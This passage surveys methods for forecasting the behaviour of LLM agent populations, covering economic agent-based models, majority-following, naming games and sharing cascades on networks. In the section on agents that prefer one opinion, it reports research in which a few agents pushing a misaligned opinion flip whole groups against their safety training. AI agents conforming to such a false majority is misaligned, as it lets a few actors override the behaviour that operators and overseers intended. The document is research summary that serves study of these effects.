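*The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026) presents the same nine-year result in a more flattering comparison, with average errors of 0.91 points for WIFO, an Austrian research institute, and 1.15 for the European Commission. The yearly forecasts and outcomes in Jaraiz give average errors of about 0.58 for WIFO and 0.54 for the Commission. Different revisions of the growth figures may account for some of the gap. A claim that a model matches professional forecasters therefore depends heavily on which record of their errors one uses.

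The one-table model was much less reliable outside Austria. It did fairly well for Sweden, missing by 1.27 points on average over nine years. For Germany it forecast too much growth every year, by 3.68 points on average. Jaraiz blames German exports, which depend on foreign demand, while the model assumes that foreign buyers will keep up their purchases. He also left out runs that ended in runaway inflation or mass bankruptcy. That is reasonable if such collapses are faults in the simulation, but it means the model cannot estimate the probability of a real collapse.

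### Epidemics and conditional scenarios

Epidemic forecasters have had more practice at recording forecasts before the outcomes are known. From 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from many research groups and combined them into a single forecast. Because the groups submitted their forecasts in advance, they could not adjust their models to fit the outcomes. However, most of the forecasts did not come from agent-based models, so the hub's overall accuracy is little evidence of how well those models forecast.

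A separate project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, collected projections that depended on stated assumptions, such as how many people would get vaccinated. These projections are harder to score because the assumptions may not hold. If a group projects 10,000 deaths with high vaccination and vaccination turns out to be low, a count of 20,000 does not show that the group was wrong. One remedy is to rerun the same model with the conditions that actually occurred and compare the new output with the outcome.

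Poledna and colleagues similarly gave their model of Austria the actual paths of exports, imports and government spending. This reduced its error for GDP three years ahead from 2.97% to about 1.26%. The agent-based model was about 12% more accurate than an autoregression with the same information, but again the difference was not significant. More than half of the original error came from not knowing these three quantities, which the model does not try to explain.

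They also plotted a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Actual growth fell outside this range in two of the 12 quarters from 2011 to 2013, compared with about one expected miss. This is a reasonable result, though it covers only one starting point and relies on the same advance information.

Jaraiz fed a 19-month timeline of COVID-19 shocks into his model of Austria, and simulated GDP fell by 4.62% in the first year, roughly 70% of the actual 6.6% fall. The simulation tests how well the model spreads a known shock from one industry to another. It is a scenario rather than a forecast, and could not have been used in 2019 to predict the recession, because the modeller had to supply the pandemic as an input.

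Poledna and colleagues used their model to estimate Austria's recovery from its lockdowns and concluded that it could take several years. They note that their results were close to those of the country's main forecasting institutions. This agreement is reassuring, but the forecasts could all have been wrong.

### What made these forecasts possible

The better results depended on detailed starting data. The Austrian model could attempt a forecast only because its agents began with the incomes, debts and suppliers of a real economy. Starting data can be better still for AI populations, because an operator can record the exact prompt, memory and contacts of each of its own agents at any time, instead of relying on a census taken once a decade. The operator would still have to assume how other people's agents behave, as the one-table model did for Germany's foreign customers.

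Accounting rules also helped by limiting how far the national totals can drift. A simulated household cannot spend money without some firm receiving it, and a firm cannot sell goods that nobody made. These constraints hold even if the rules for how people behave are somewhat wrong. Meligrana and colleagues' software checks after every step that GDP equals the sum of all spending.

Most AI populations have few such constraints. A thousand agents can share the same post without using anything up, and no law fixes how many of them must agree. Agents that trade or share a computing budget are closer to an economy, because what one agent spends is no longer available to the others. Even then, a forecaster should check how much of the result comes from the constraints alone. In EconAgent, the constraints produced Okun's law regardless of what the households decided.

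Economies also change slowly. GDP is usually within a percent or two of its level in the previous quarter, which is why errors one quarter ahead were only about half a percent and why an AR(1) is so hard to beat. In a group of AI agents, a cascade might grow from 50 agents to nearly all 1,000 in ten rounds, and those rounds might take a few minutes. Even a forecast for the next hour could then be long-range, because the agents would have time to influence one another many times.

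The clearest advantage of AI populations is that forecasts about them can be scored repeatedly. Austria went through the 2010s only once, so a model of its economy has only one version of that decade to be tested against. Baumann and Starnini ran 14,400 cascades with their LLM agents. With that many outcomes, a forecaster can check whether stated probabilities are reliable, which the economic studies could barely do. Populations in actual use lose much of this advantage because each has a single history, which may be short if the operator soon replaces the language model behind the agents.

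## Forecasting a mixed group from the measured response of one agent

The agent-based model of Austria's economy had to rely on assumptions about how households and firms form expectations, whereas someone forecasting the behavior of LLM agents can measure the agents' response function.

The simplest use for such a measurement is to forecast a mixed group, in which every agent can meet or see every other. If the agents also share a language model and a prompt, one response function describes all of them.

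### Measuring the response

The forecaster writes the prompt an agent would receive inside the group. The prompt might list 49 other agents, 30 of whom support option A. The forecaster then repeats the query many times for each number of supporters, as Baumann and Starnini did. If the true probability is 50%, the share of A answers will typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points in 200 queries and about 1.1 in 2,000.

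Some models allow a shortcut. Before producing a word, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the answer must be one of two words, with scores w₁ and w₂, the probability of the first is

P₁ = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. At T = 0.5, a word whose score is higher by 1 has a probability of 88%. One query gives this number without any sampling error. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, read off the probabilities of four models in this way. They had the models answer first and give reasons afterwards. A model that reasons before it answers would still need repeated queries, because its scores depend on the reasoning it has just written, which varies from one query to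 the next.

### Following the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured how strongly LLM agents follow a majority when nothing else favours either option. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

The agents start evenly split between two opinions. The program then picks one agent at random and sends the language model a list of all the other agents, each with a random name and its current opinion. The prompt calls them the agent's friends and asks which opinion the agent wants to support. It offers no reward for agreeing. The agent has no memory and does not see its own previous opinion. The opinions are the letters k and z, because the models were strongly biased toward "yes" over "no", and the program swaps the letters at random to cancel any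 remaining bias.

The mean opinion m is the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a 60–40 split gives 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues estimated how often an agent chose the first opinion at each value of m, and found that for nine of ten models the results closely followed the curve

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

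The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The single parameter β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent picks either side with equal probability, and at very high values it always joins the larger side. Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned slightly against small majorities.

Suppose 60% of the group supports the first opinion. An agent with β = 1.5 will choose it with probability ½[tanh(0.3) + 1] = 0.646, so support will rise above 60% as the agents take their turns. An agent with β = 0.95 will choose it with probability 0.594, so support will fall.

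A short calculation shows where this movement stops. In a large group, a fraction P(m) of the agents who update will choose the first opinion, which counts as +1, and the rest will choose the second, which counts as −1. Their mean opinion is

P(m) − [1 − P(m)] = 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm)

The mean opinion of the whole group moves towards this value, and it stops moving when the two are equal:

m = tanh(βm)

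This is a mean-field theory. Averaging over the population is usually an approximation, but here each agent sees the whole group, so the calculation leaves out only random fluctuations. Physicists use the same equation for the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

An even split, m = 0, always solves the equation. For small m, tanh(βm) is nearly equal to βm, so if β is below 1, a small majority shrinks back to an even split. If β is above 1, it grows until the curve flattens enough that tanh(βm) equals m. Repeated substitution finds this value. With β = 1.5 and a start at m = 0.2, the next values are tanh(1.5 × 0.2) = 0.29 and tanh(1.5 × 0.29) = 0.41, and the sequence climbs to 0.86.

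| β | Probability that an agent joins a unanimous group | Final mean opinion | Larger side's share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 98% |

The theory forecasts the size of the final majority, but not always which opinion will hold it. For each possible majority, there is an equally large one in which the other opinion wins, so if a group starts evenly split, the theory can only give each opinion a 50% chance of winning.

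### How precisely a forecaster needs to know β

A small error in measuring one agent can change the forecast for the whole group. In the first two rows of the table, the rates at which one agent joins a unanimous group differ by three percentage points, but one group stays evenly split while the other has a three-to-one majority. Measuring this rate with 200 queries gives a standard error of about two points here. For an agent whose true β is 1.1, the resulting 95% range for β would typically be about 0.87 to 1.33, and the forecasts across that range run from an even split to a majority of nearly 90%.

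A forecaster would need roughly 19,000 queries at β = 1.1, but about 1,200 at β = 1.5, to forecast the final mean opinion to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Both figures assume that the tanh curve is exactly right and that every query shows the agent a unanimous group. Checking the curve would take additional queries at other values of m.

For small groups, a measurement this precise may not be worthwhile. A run in which 50 agents each update ten times takes 500 queries, so 19,000 queries would be enough for 38 complete runs of the real group. The measurement is more useful if β is well away from 1, the group is large, or the forecaster wants to try many starting points.

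### The group size at which consensus fails

A majority of 93% is not a consensus. De Marzo and colleagues counted a group as coordinated only if every agent agreed, which requires a higher β in larger groups. When β is large, the number of dissenters that the theory leaves is about Ne^(−2β), where N is the size of the group. If this number is below about one, chance will soon remove the last dissenter. Setting it equal to one gives

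β = ½ ln N

which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. A group of 50 with β = 1.5 would have three or four dissenters at any time, and they would seldom all change sides together. Above the threshold, the time to consensus grows with the logarithm of N, so even large groups agree quickly. Below it, the time grows exponentially, and in practice large groups never agree.

De Marzo and colleagues reached the same formula by comparing how far the final mean opinion falls short of 1 with the size of the random fluctuations. Their last step drops a constant of about 0.35. If β stayed the same at every group size, keeping the constant would halve the size of the largest group that can agree, so the sizes they report are rough.

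The experiment consisted of 20 simulations for each of five models, with 50 agents per simulation and about ten updates per agent. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo groups reached full agreement in every simulation, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo groups never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement but did not reach it before the simulations ended.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew. The critical group size is the size at which β falls to the threshold, which rises as the group grows. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. In a separate simulation, De Marzo and colleagues started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and let any group that failed to agree split in two. The groups kept splitting until they were small, and one that did not split further had 25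 agents, which fits a critical size of about 30.

The theory also predicted how long agreement would take. For GPT-4 Turbo, the average time rose slowly with group size, as it does in the magnet model with β = 3.75. The averages come from five runs at most sizes, but only three at 500 agents and one at 1,000, so the match with the theory at the largest sizes is only suggestive. Most of the comparisons concern whether a group agrees and how fast, which is a coarser test than predicting the size of a majority.

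Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, quotes De Marzo as saying that "a single measured number is enough to predict" how a group will behave, which is right for a given model, group size and prompt. A forecaster who measured β with 10 agents and used it for 500 would overestimate agreement for most of the models. The wording of the prompt can also matter. Two of five versions of the request made Llama 3 70B respond very differently, in a way the tanh curve did not describe well, and one had the same effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a lesser extent.

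Other tests of a model cannot replace measuring its response directly. When De Marzo and colleagues asked the models to name the more frequent letter in a list, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time on nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo. Yet it barely followed majorities when the letters were presented as its friends' opinions. The critical size grew roughly exponentially with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet lay far above that trend. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so a forecaster would have to measure newer agents separately.

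### Agents that prefer one opinion

De Marzo and colleagues used meaningless letters, which removed the preference for one answer that agents have on most real questions. In a follow-up preprint, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions about topics such as environmental policy. According to Dolan, the agents tended both to follow the majority and to favor particular positions.

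A standard way to add a preference to the magnet model is to include a constant, h:

m = tanh(βm + h)

With β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, for example, an agent facing an evenly split group will pick its preferred opinion 55% of the time. The equation then has three solutions for the mean opinion, at about 0.89, −0.21 and −0.80. The middle one is unstable and acts as a tipping point. If the mean opinion starts above −0.21, about 95% of agents end up holding their preferred opinion. If it starts below −0.21, with more than about 60% of agents on the other side, 90% end up holding the opinion they would be slightly less likely to choose on their own. If each agent in a group of 50 picks its starting opinion by flipping a coin, about 6% of such groups will start below the tipping point.

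A stronger preference removes this danger. At h = 0.3, an agent facing an even split picks its preferred opinion 65% of the time, the two negative solutions disappear, and the preferred opinion wins wherever the group starts. To forecast such a group, one has to measure both h and β and know the group's starting point.

The preprint's simulations of 50 agents behaved similarly. Dolan reports that groups often remained for a long time in states that went against the agents' own preferences or safety training, because early interactions had created a false majority. A few agents that always supported a misaligned opinion could flip the rest, and the group stayed flipped after the researchers removed those few. A possible explanation from the equation is that the ordinary agents can keep the group at the −0.80 solution on their own once it has reached it.

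### The naming game

In the naming game, randomly paired agents each choose a word from a short list without knowing their partner's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. The agents never see the whole group. Researchers have long used the game to study how conventions arise without anyone imposing them.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 LLM agents play the naming game with ten letters as the words. Agents earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt included the choices and points from its last five interactions, but not the fact that it belonged to a group. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, with 20 to 40 runs per model.

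Every model's groups settled on a single letter, and all except the groups of Llama 2, the least advanced model, did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

Since the letters were meaningless, each should have won about equally often, but some won far more often than others. To check whether the agents preferred those letters from the start, the researchers reduced the list to Q and M and recorded 10,000 first choices by Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories. The agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Their second choices were also about even. By the third interaction, however, they chose M 56.3% of the time, and the preference then grew as more agents met partners who used M.

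The preference came from how the agents responded to particular histories. After failing to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent played M next with probability 0.85. When the letters were swapped, so that it had first played Q against M and then M against Q, it played Q next with probability only 0.45. A forecaster who had measured only the agent's first choice would have wrongly given each letter a 50% chance of becoming the convention. The response function therefore has to cover the histories that agents will have.

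Ashery and colleagues also tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established convention. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter, then added stubborn agents that always played the other. For human groups, theoretical models put the share needed between 10% and 40%, and controlled experiments support about 25%. For LLM groups, the share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model and on which letter held the majority. The lowest share, 2%, was a single agent in a group of 48 run on Llama 3. With Llama 3.1, groups that had settled on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any stubborn agents.

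Using the human threshold of 25% would have given poor forecasts for many of these groups. Each measured threshold is the smallest minority that flipped the group within a time limit, which was 30 rounds for three of the four models, so a smaller minority might succeed in a longer run.

### Small groups and large groups

Flint and colleagues used a surrogate to extend the naming game to groups of up to about 10,000 agents. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, including the empty one. The researchers measured the probability that an agent would choose each word given each memory, and stored the results. In the simulation, each agent looks up the probabilities for its current memory and draws a word accordingly.

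They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a version of Qwen, with 11 pairs of socially loaded words such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24 agents, each run 1,000 times, the interactions sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where none existed. Agents from all four models were about equally inclined towards "her" before interacting, but Qwen and Phi groups tended to settle on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

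For comparison, Flint and colleagues ran a standard hand-written version of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed preference. This version can strengthen a preference but cannot create or reverse one. It matched Phi-4's groups best, but even for them it was far off on five of the 11 word pairs. Unlike the stored probabilities, the hand-written rule left out the effect of memory.

When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won more often in larger groups. It won 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and essentially all with 1,000. A single early match fills much of the memory of a group of three, so luck has a large influence. In a group of 1,000, chance differences between early matches nearly cancel out, and a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the result.

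The group size at which chance stopped affecting the outcome varied with the model and the word pair. Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall" settled on the same word every time, even in groups of two, whereas chance still mattered for around 10,000 Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White". Group size could also change which word was favoured. Llama agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", and the preference reversed only in groups of six or more, so a laboratory test with five agents would have given the wrong forecast for a group of 50.

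### The rate equation

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with a mean-field theory. It tracks xₖ, the fraction of agents whose memory is in state k, for all 1,365 states at once:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term removes agents from state k as they interact. The double sum adds the agents that end an interaction in state k. The probability that a random pair consists of an agent in state i and a partner in state j is xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then ends up in state k.

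These probabilities come directly from the measured responses. If an agent in state i plays Q with probability 0.7 and its partner plays Q with probability 0.4, the agent adds "played Q, saw Q" to its memory with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. It adds "played Q, saw M" with probability 0.42, "played M, saw Q" with probability 0.12, and "played M, saw M" with probability 0.18. If its memory is full, the oldest interaction drops out.

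At a fixed point of the equation, every dxₖ/dt is zero and the group no longer changes. The two consensus states, in which every memory contains only one word, are the obvious candidates, but each is a fixed point only if an agent with such a memory is certain to repeat the word. To test whether a fixed point is stable, one adds a few agents with other memories and calculates whether their number shrinks or grows. It shrinks if the largest eigenvalue of the linearised equation is negative and grows if that eigenvalue is positive.

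For Llama agents choosing between "White" and "African", the eigenvalues in the study's 2025 preprint are 0.433 for a consensus on "White" and −0.453 for one on "African". The positive value means that a "White" consensus would collapse after a small disturbance, much as Ashery and colleagues' Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter on their own.

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, both consensus states were stable for all 11 word pairs, so the word a group settles on depends on where it starts. Large groups that start with empty memories always reach the stronger word, but a group that has already settled on the weaker one stays there unless it is disturbed enough. A forecast for agents already in use would need their current memories as well as their response function.

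### Where theory and simulation part

The rate equation leaves out randomness, so it forecasts small groups poorly. It predicts that GPT-4o agents will always choose "African" over "White". For groups of three, a forecaster who stated this as a 100% probability would get an average Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. For groups of 100, the average would be 0.02. The surrogate simulation avoids this problem because it draws each choice at random and can use the group's actual size. For groups of three, stating its probability of 59.9% would score 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%, because the outcome for so few agents is highly uncertain.

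A few groups did not reach consensus. For Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", both consensus states are unstable, and the equation predicts a lasting mixture of the two words. Large simulated groups did stay mixed, but small ones could still agree by chance. For Qwen agents choosing between "husband" and "wife", a consensus on the weaker word is on the borderline between stable and unstable. Large groups always settled on the stronger word, but a few small ones had not settled on either word when their runs ended, after up to 1,000 rounds.

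A simulation built on stored probabilities could also differ from a group of real LLM agents. In the preprint, Flint and colleagues compared the stored probabilities for Phi-4 with 1,000 freely written answers for each of 64 memories. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. They also ran real groups of several sizes for three combinations of model and word pair, and each word's share of wins closely matched its share in the simulation. Each real share came from 50 runs, or only 20 for Llama, so a typical error of 7 to 11 percentage points could have gone unnoticed where the outcome was close to even.

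These comparisons are good evidence that measured responses can forecast a naming game, but they do not test whether agents would respond the same way to a different task. Flint and colleagues did try a version in which agents gave brief reasons for their choices, and larger groups again became more predictable.

Larger groups of De Marzo and colleagues' agents found it harder to agree, while larger naming-game groups nearly always agreed and did so more predictably. The difference probably comes from the prompts. In the first experiment, the prompt lists the whole group, so it gets longer as the group grows, and β falls. In the naming game, an agent's prompt contains five past interactions whether the group has 10 members or 10,000, so the agent's response function stays the same. Before reusing a measurement at a new group size, a forecaster should check whether the size changes the prompt.

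All of these groups consisted of copies of one model that could all meet or see one another. A group of unlike agents introduces additional forecast errors. Baumann and Starnini found that on networks, an agent's response can also depend on how many contacts it has.

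## Forecasting cascades on networks of AI agents

On a social network, an agent sees only what its contacts do, and some agents have far more contacts than others. An agent's degree is its number of contacts. If agents with different degrees respond differently, a single response function cannot describe them all. Baumann and Starnini measured the response at each degree and tested whether those measurements could forecast cascades, in which agents share a post after seeing their contacts share it.

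The study used four posts: "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". Each agent received a prompt with instructions to act as a social media user who wants to maximize engagement, and with the information that m of the k peers it followed supported the post.

A cascade starts with a random set of agents that share the post. In each round, the program queries every non-sharing agent that has had at least one more contact share the post since its last decision. An agent that answers YES remains a sharer, while one that answers NO is queried again if more of its contacts share. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers.

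The cascades ran on three kinds of network, each with 1,000 agents. In the sparse and denser networks, links connect random pairs of agents, who average two contacts in the sparse network and five in the denser one. In the unequal network, agents join one at a time, and each links to three agents already there. Agents in this network average close to six contacts, but 71% have only three to five, and the best-connected agent in any of these networks has 155.

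### How the response changes with degree

Older theories assumed a rule for how people respond to their contacts. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) used a threshold rule to explain how a small shock can occasionally set off a very large cascade. An agent acts once a fixed fraction of its contacts have acted, so 2 out of 10 contacts acting has the same effect as 20 out of 100.

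The probability that a mistral:7b agent shared a post depended on both how many of its contacts had shared it and how many contacts it had. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, the probability was at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had shared, which is the same fraction, it was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 6 of them had, but with 152 contacts it took between 12 and 18.

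Data on people would not have filled the gap. Baumann and Starnini cite *Local cascades induced global contagion* (2016), in which Skype users adopted something new after a certain fraction of their contacts had, and that fraction appeared not to depend on how many contacts they had. They also cite studies of Twitter in which users with many connections were less likely to share any given message.

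The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's two contacts had shared a post, the agent almost always shared the gun post, but shared "Migration must be stopped" only 4% of the time. Agents with many contacts responded similarly to all four posts.

### From single decisions to a cascade

The measured probability f(m, k) describes one decision, but an agent may decide several times. By the time m of its contacts have shared, it has had a chance to share when one had, when two had, and so on up to m. Each query is independent, so the chance of refusing every time is the product of the separate chances of refusing. The chance of having shared is therefore

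F(m, k) = 1 − ∏ (1 − f(m′, k))

where m′ runs from 1 to m. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.2 when one contact has shared, 0.5 when two have and 0.9 when three have. By the third exposure, its chance of having shared is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.96.

An agent like this is equivalent to one of Granovetter's rioters with a randomly drawn threshold, where F(m, k) is the chance that the threshold is m or lower. The order in which the contacts share therefore does not affect how far the post eventually spreads.

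One way to forecast a cascade is to run a surrogate simulation based on f(m, k). Baumann and Starnini did this, and also calculated the cascade's final size directly with a mean-field theory from *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (Gleeson and Cahalane, 2007).

The theory works with q, the probability that a link leads to an agent that shares. Let ρ₀ be the fraction of agents that share at the start. Then

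q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σₖ wₖ A(k, q)

The agent at the far end of the link is an initial sharer with probability ρ₀. Otherwise it has to respond to its other k − 1 contacts, each of which shares with the same probability q, which is why q appears on both sides. A(k, q) is the average of F(m, k) over the possible numbers of sharers among those contacts. For an agent with three contacts, two of them remain, so

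A(3, q) = 2q(1 − q) F(1, 3) + q² F(2, 3)

The weight wₖ is the probability that a link leads to an agent of degree k. It equals k times the fraction of agents with that degree, divided by the average degree, because an agent with ten contacts is at the end of ten links.

We can solve the equation by substituting q = 0 into the right-hand side, then substituting each result back in until q stops changing. The final cascade size then comes from the same kind of average, taken over all agents and all k of each agent's contacts.

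Suppose every agent in a network has exactly three contacts and 1% of agents share the gun post at the start. The measured probability of sharing when one of three contacts has shared is 0.82, and we assume it stays at 0.82 for each later exposure. Then q rises from 0.010 to 0.026, 0.052 and 0.093, and eventually to 0.95, and about 99% of the agents end up sharing. If the probability at the first exposure were 0.45 instead, and later exposures stayed at 0.82, q would level off at 0.09 and only about 13% of the agents would share.

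The difference arises early, when hardly any agent has more than one sharing contact. A new sharer with three contacts can still spread the post to two of them. Each new sharer therefore leads to 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 more on average, so the cascade grows. With 0.45 instead of 0.82, the average is 0.90, and the cascade dies out unless many agents share at the start. Watts had already found the condition for growth, that this average exceeds 1, for threshold models. For a general network, the average is Σₖ wₖ (k − 1) F(1, k).

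This calculation is much more informative than a statistical summary of past cascades. In *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes*, Ormerod and Evans (2011) simulated agents that followed a simple threshold rule and used regressions to try to predict cascade sizes. On average, the regressions explained 32% of the variance on random networks and 46% on scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many contacts.

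### The gun-rights post

Averaging over degrees produces the mistake in the illustration. A forecaster might average the measured responses across all degrees in the sparse network, at each fraction of sharing contacts, and assign the average to every agent. For the gun post, when a third of an agent's contacts have shared, the average probability of sharing is 0.45, but agents with three contacts share with probability 0.82.

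On the sparse network, the growth figure for the gun post is 0.79, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. Agents with two or three contacts account for about 0.72 of the 0.79, so an error in their response matters a great deal. Because the figure is below 1, a single sharer would not be enough to start a large cascade, but it is close enough to 1 that a small group could. The theory predicts a tipping point at 1.6% of agents, or 16 out of 1,000, where the cascade's final size jumps to about 73% of agents. That is nearly everyone the post could reach, because only about 80% of agents belong to the network's main connected part.

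The forecast based on the average response misses this cascade and underestimates the final size by up to 50 percentage points. The full simulations with LLM agents produced the cascade, but the average final size passed half of the population when about 3% of agents were initial sharers, rather than 1.6%. In a population of 1,000, chance makes the jump less sharp.

The table shows the fraction of initial sharers at which the theory forecasts that the post will reach half of the agents. The theory uses the response measured at each degree.

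| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 3 contacts has | Sparse network | Denser network | Unequal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | 0.02 | not by 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| The police should be defunded | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

In the LLM simulations, the corresponding values ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% on the denser network and from 5.6% to 14.7% on the unequal one. The forecasts were close to these values, with slightly larger errors on the unequal network.

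### What happens when a forecaster ignores degree

On the unequal network, forecasts from the average response missed the final size by 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post. These errors are averages over starting sizes from 0.5% to 30%, measured against the surrogate simulation that used the full response.

The average is inaccurate there because it gives equal weight to each of the 147 degrees (numbers of contacts) in the network, however many agents have that degree. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of the population but get 94% of the weight. These agents share after a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared, so the average makes ordinary agents seem much too willing to share. For "Migration must be limited", the average response passes 50% when a fifth of contacts have shared, but agents with three to five contacts reach that level only when between 37%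 and 46% have. The forecast is therefore that every post will take over the network if 1% of agents or fewer share it initially, while the true tipping points are between 4% and 13%.

Weighting each degree by the number of agents that have it seems fairer, and it cut the mean error across the 12 combinations of post and network from 14.0 to 9.0 percentage points. Weighting each degree by how often links lead to agents with that degree cut the error to 7.6 points. The error for the gun post on the unequal network stayed at about 15 points with both methods.

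Forecasts are even less accurate in most cases when they use a response measured in one large mixed group, such as those of De Marzo and colleagues. Baumann and Starnini imitated this by giving every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. Starting from 0.5% initial sharers, the post takes over every network if one sharer among three contacts counts as a third of a large group, but it hardly spreads if that sharer counts as one out of 155.

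It would be convenient to keep the average response and multiply the forecast by a correction calculated from the network. This cannot work in general, because the error depends on where the average is wrong. When the two forecasts are close, the error in the final size is approximately

Δρ = Σ W(m, k) δF(m, k)

where δF(m, k) is the true chance of having shared minus the chance that the average response gives. The weight W(m, k) is never negative and is largest for the situations that agents often face as the cascade spreads. For the gun post on the sparse network, the most important situation is one sharer among a few contacts, where the average is too low. For the other three posts, the average is too high where it matters, so a correction that fixed their forecasts would make the gun forecast worse.

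Knowing how strongly the response depends on degree overall does not solve the problem either. One such measure ranged only from 0.13 to 0.15 across the four posts, but on the same network, the error relative to this measure typically differed between posts by a factor of about two.

The weight also includes an amplification factor, 1/(1 − G′), where G′ is the average number of further links to sharers that result from one extra link to a sharer. If G′ is 0.5, the extra link eventually produces two links in total, counting itself. If G′ is 0.9, the total is ten, and if G′ is 0.99, it is a hundred. G′ reaches 1 at the tipping point, so small errors in the measured response have the largest effect there.

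On the denser network, ignoring degree moved the forecast tipping point by only 1.3 to 3.9 percentage points. But for any starting size between the true and forecast tipping points, the forecast was wrong about most of the population. The error formula fails here because it assumes a small difference between the forecasts, so a forecaster has to compute both cascades in full.

### How much the agreement shows

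Baumann and Starnini point out that their surrogate is expected to agree with the LLM simulations. Each query contains only the post, m and k, and the agents have no memory, so f(m, k) describes all the agent behaviour that could affect the cascade. Drawing from the measured probabilities should give the same results as querying the model, apart from sampling error.

The experiment is still useful because it shows that the mean-field theory works on networks of 1,000 agents and that leaving out one plausible variable ruins the forecast. Few people would have guessed that a model would respond so differently to "2 out of 10" and "20 out of 100". But the experiment does not show that forecasts would succeed for agents whose prompts contain much more, such as memories or their contacts' arguments.

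Even in this simple setting, the forecasts did not match the LLM results exactly. The police post spread slightly earlier among the LLM agents than forecast from their measured response. On the denser network, the LLM results were closer to the forecast that ignored degree, even though that forecast uses less information. Sampling error may partly explain these mismatches, because the outcome can depend heavily on a handful of the measured probabilities.

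The measurement took about two million queries per post, almost all of them for the rare agents with many contacts. An agent with k contacts can see k different numbers of sharers, and each requires 200 queries, so the total grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. No agent in the sparse or denser network had more than 18 contacts, and covering every case up to 18 takes only 171 × 200 = 34,200 queries.

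By comparison, a full LLM cascade on the unequal network needs at most about 6,000 decisions, since each of its roughly 3,000 links can expose the agent at either end once. Two million queries would be enough for more than 300 complete cascades. For one post on one such network, running the LLM agents may be the better choice. The measurement is worthwhile when a forecaster wants to compare many networks or simulate much larger ones, because it needs no further queries as long as the degrees stay within the range it covers. Measuring only some of the high degrees and interpolating would avoid most of the queries, but nobody yet knows whether LLM responses are regular enough for this.

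The results also come from one small language model, one prompt and four posts. The researchers did not test whether rewording the gun post would change the unusual response to it.

Real social networks also differ from the simulated ones in that people's friends often know each other. The mean-field theory assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely linked to one another. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) extends the calculation to one class of networks with this kind of clustering, and derives a criterion for whether more clustering makes cascades larger or smaller.

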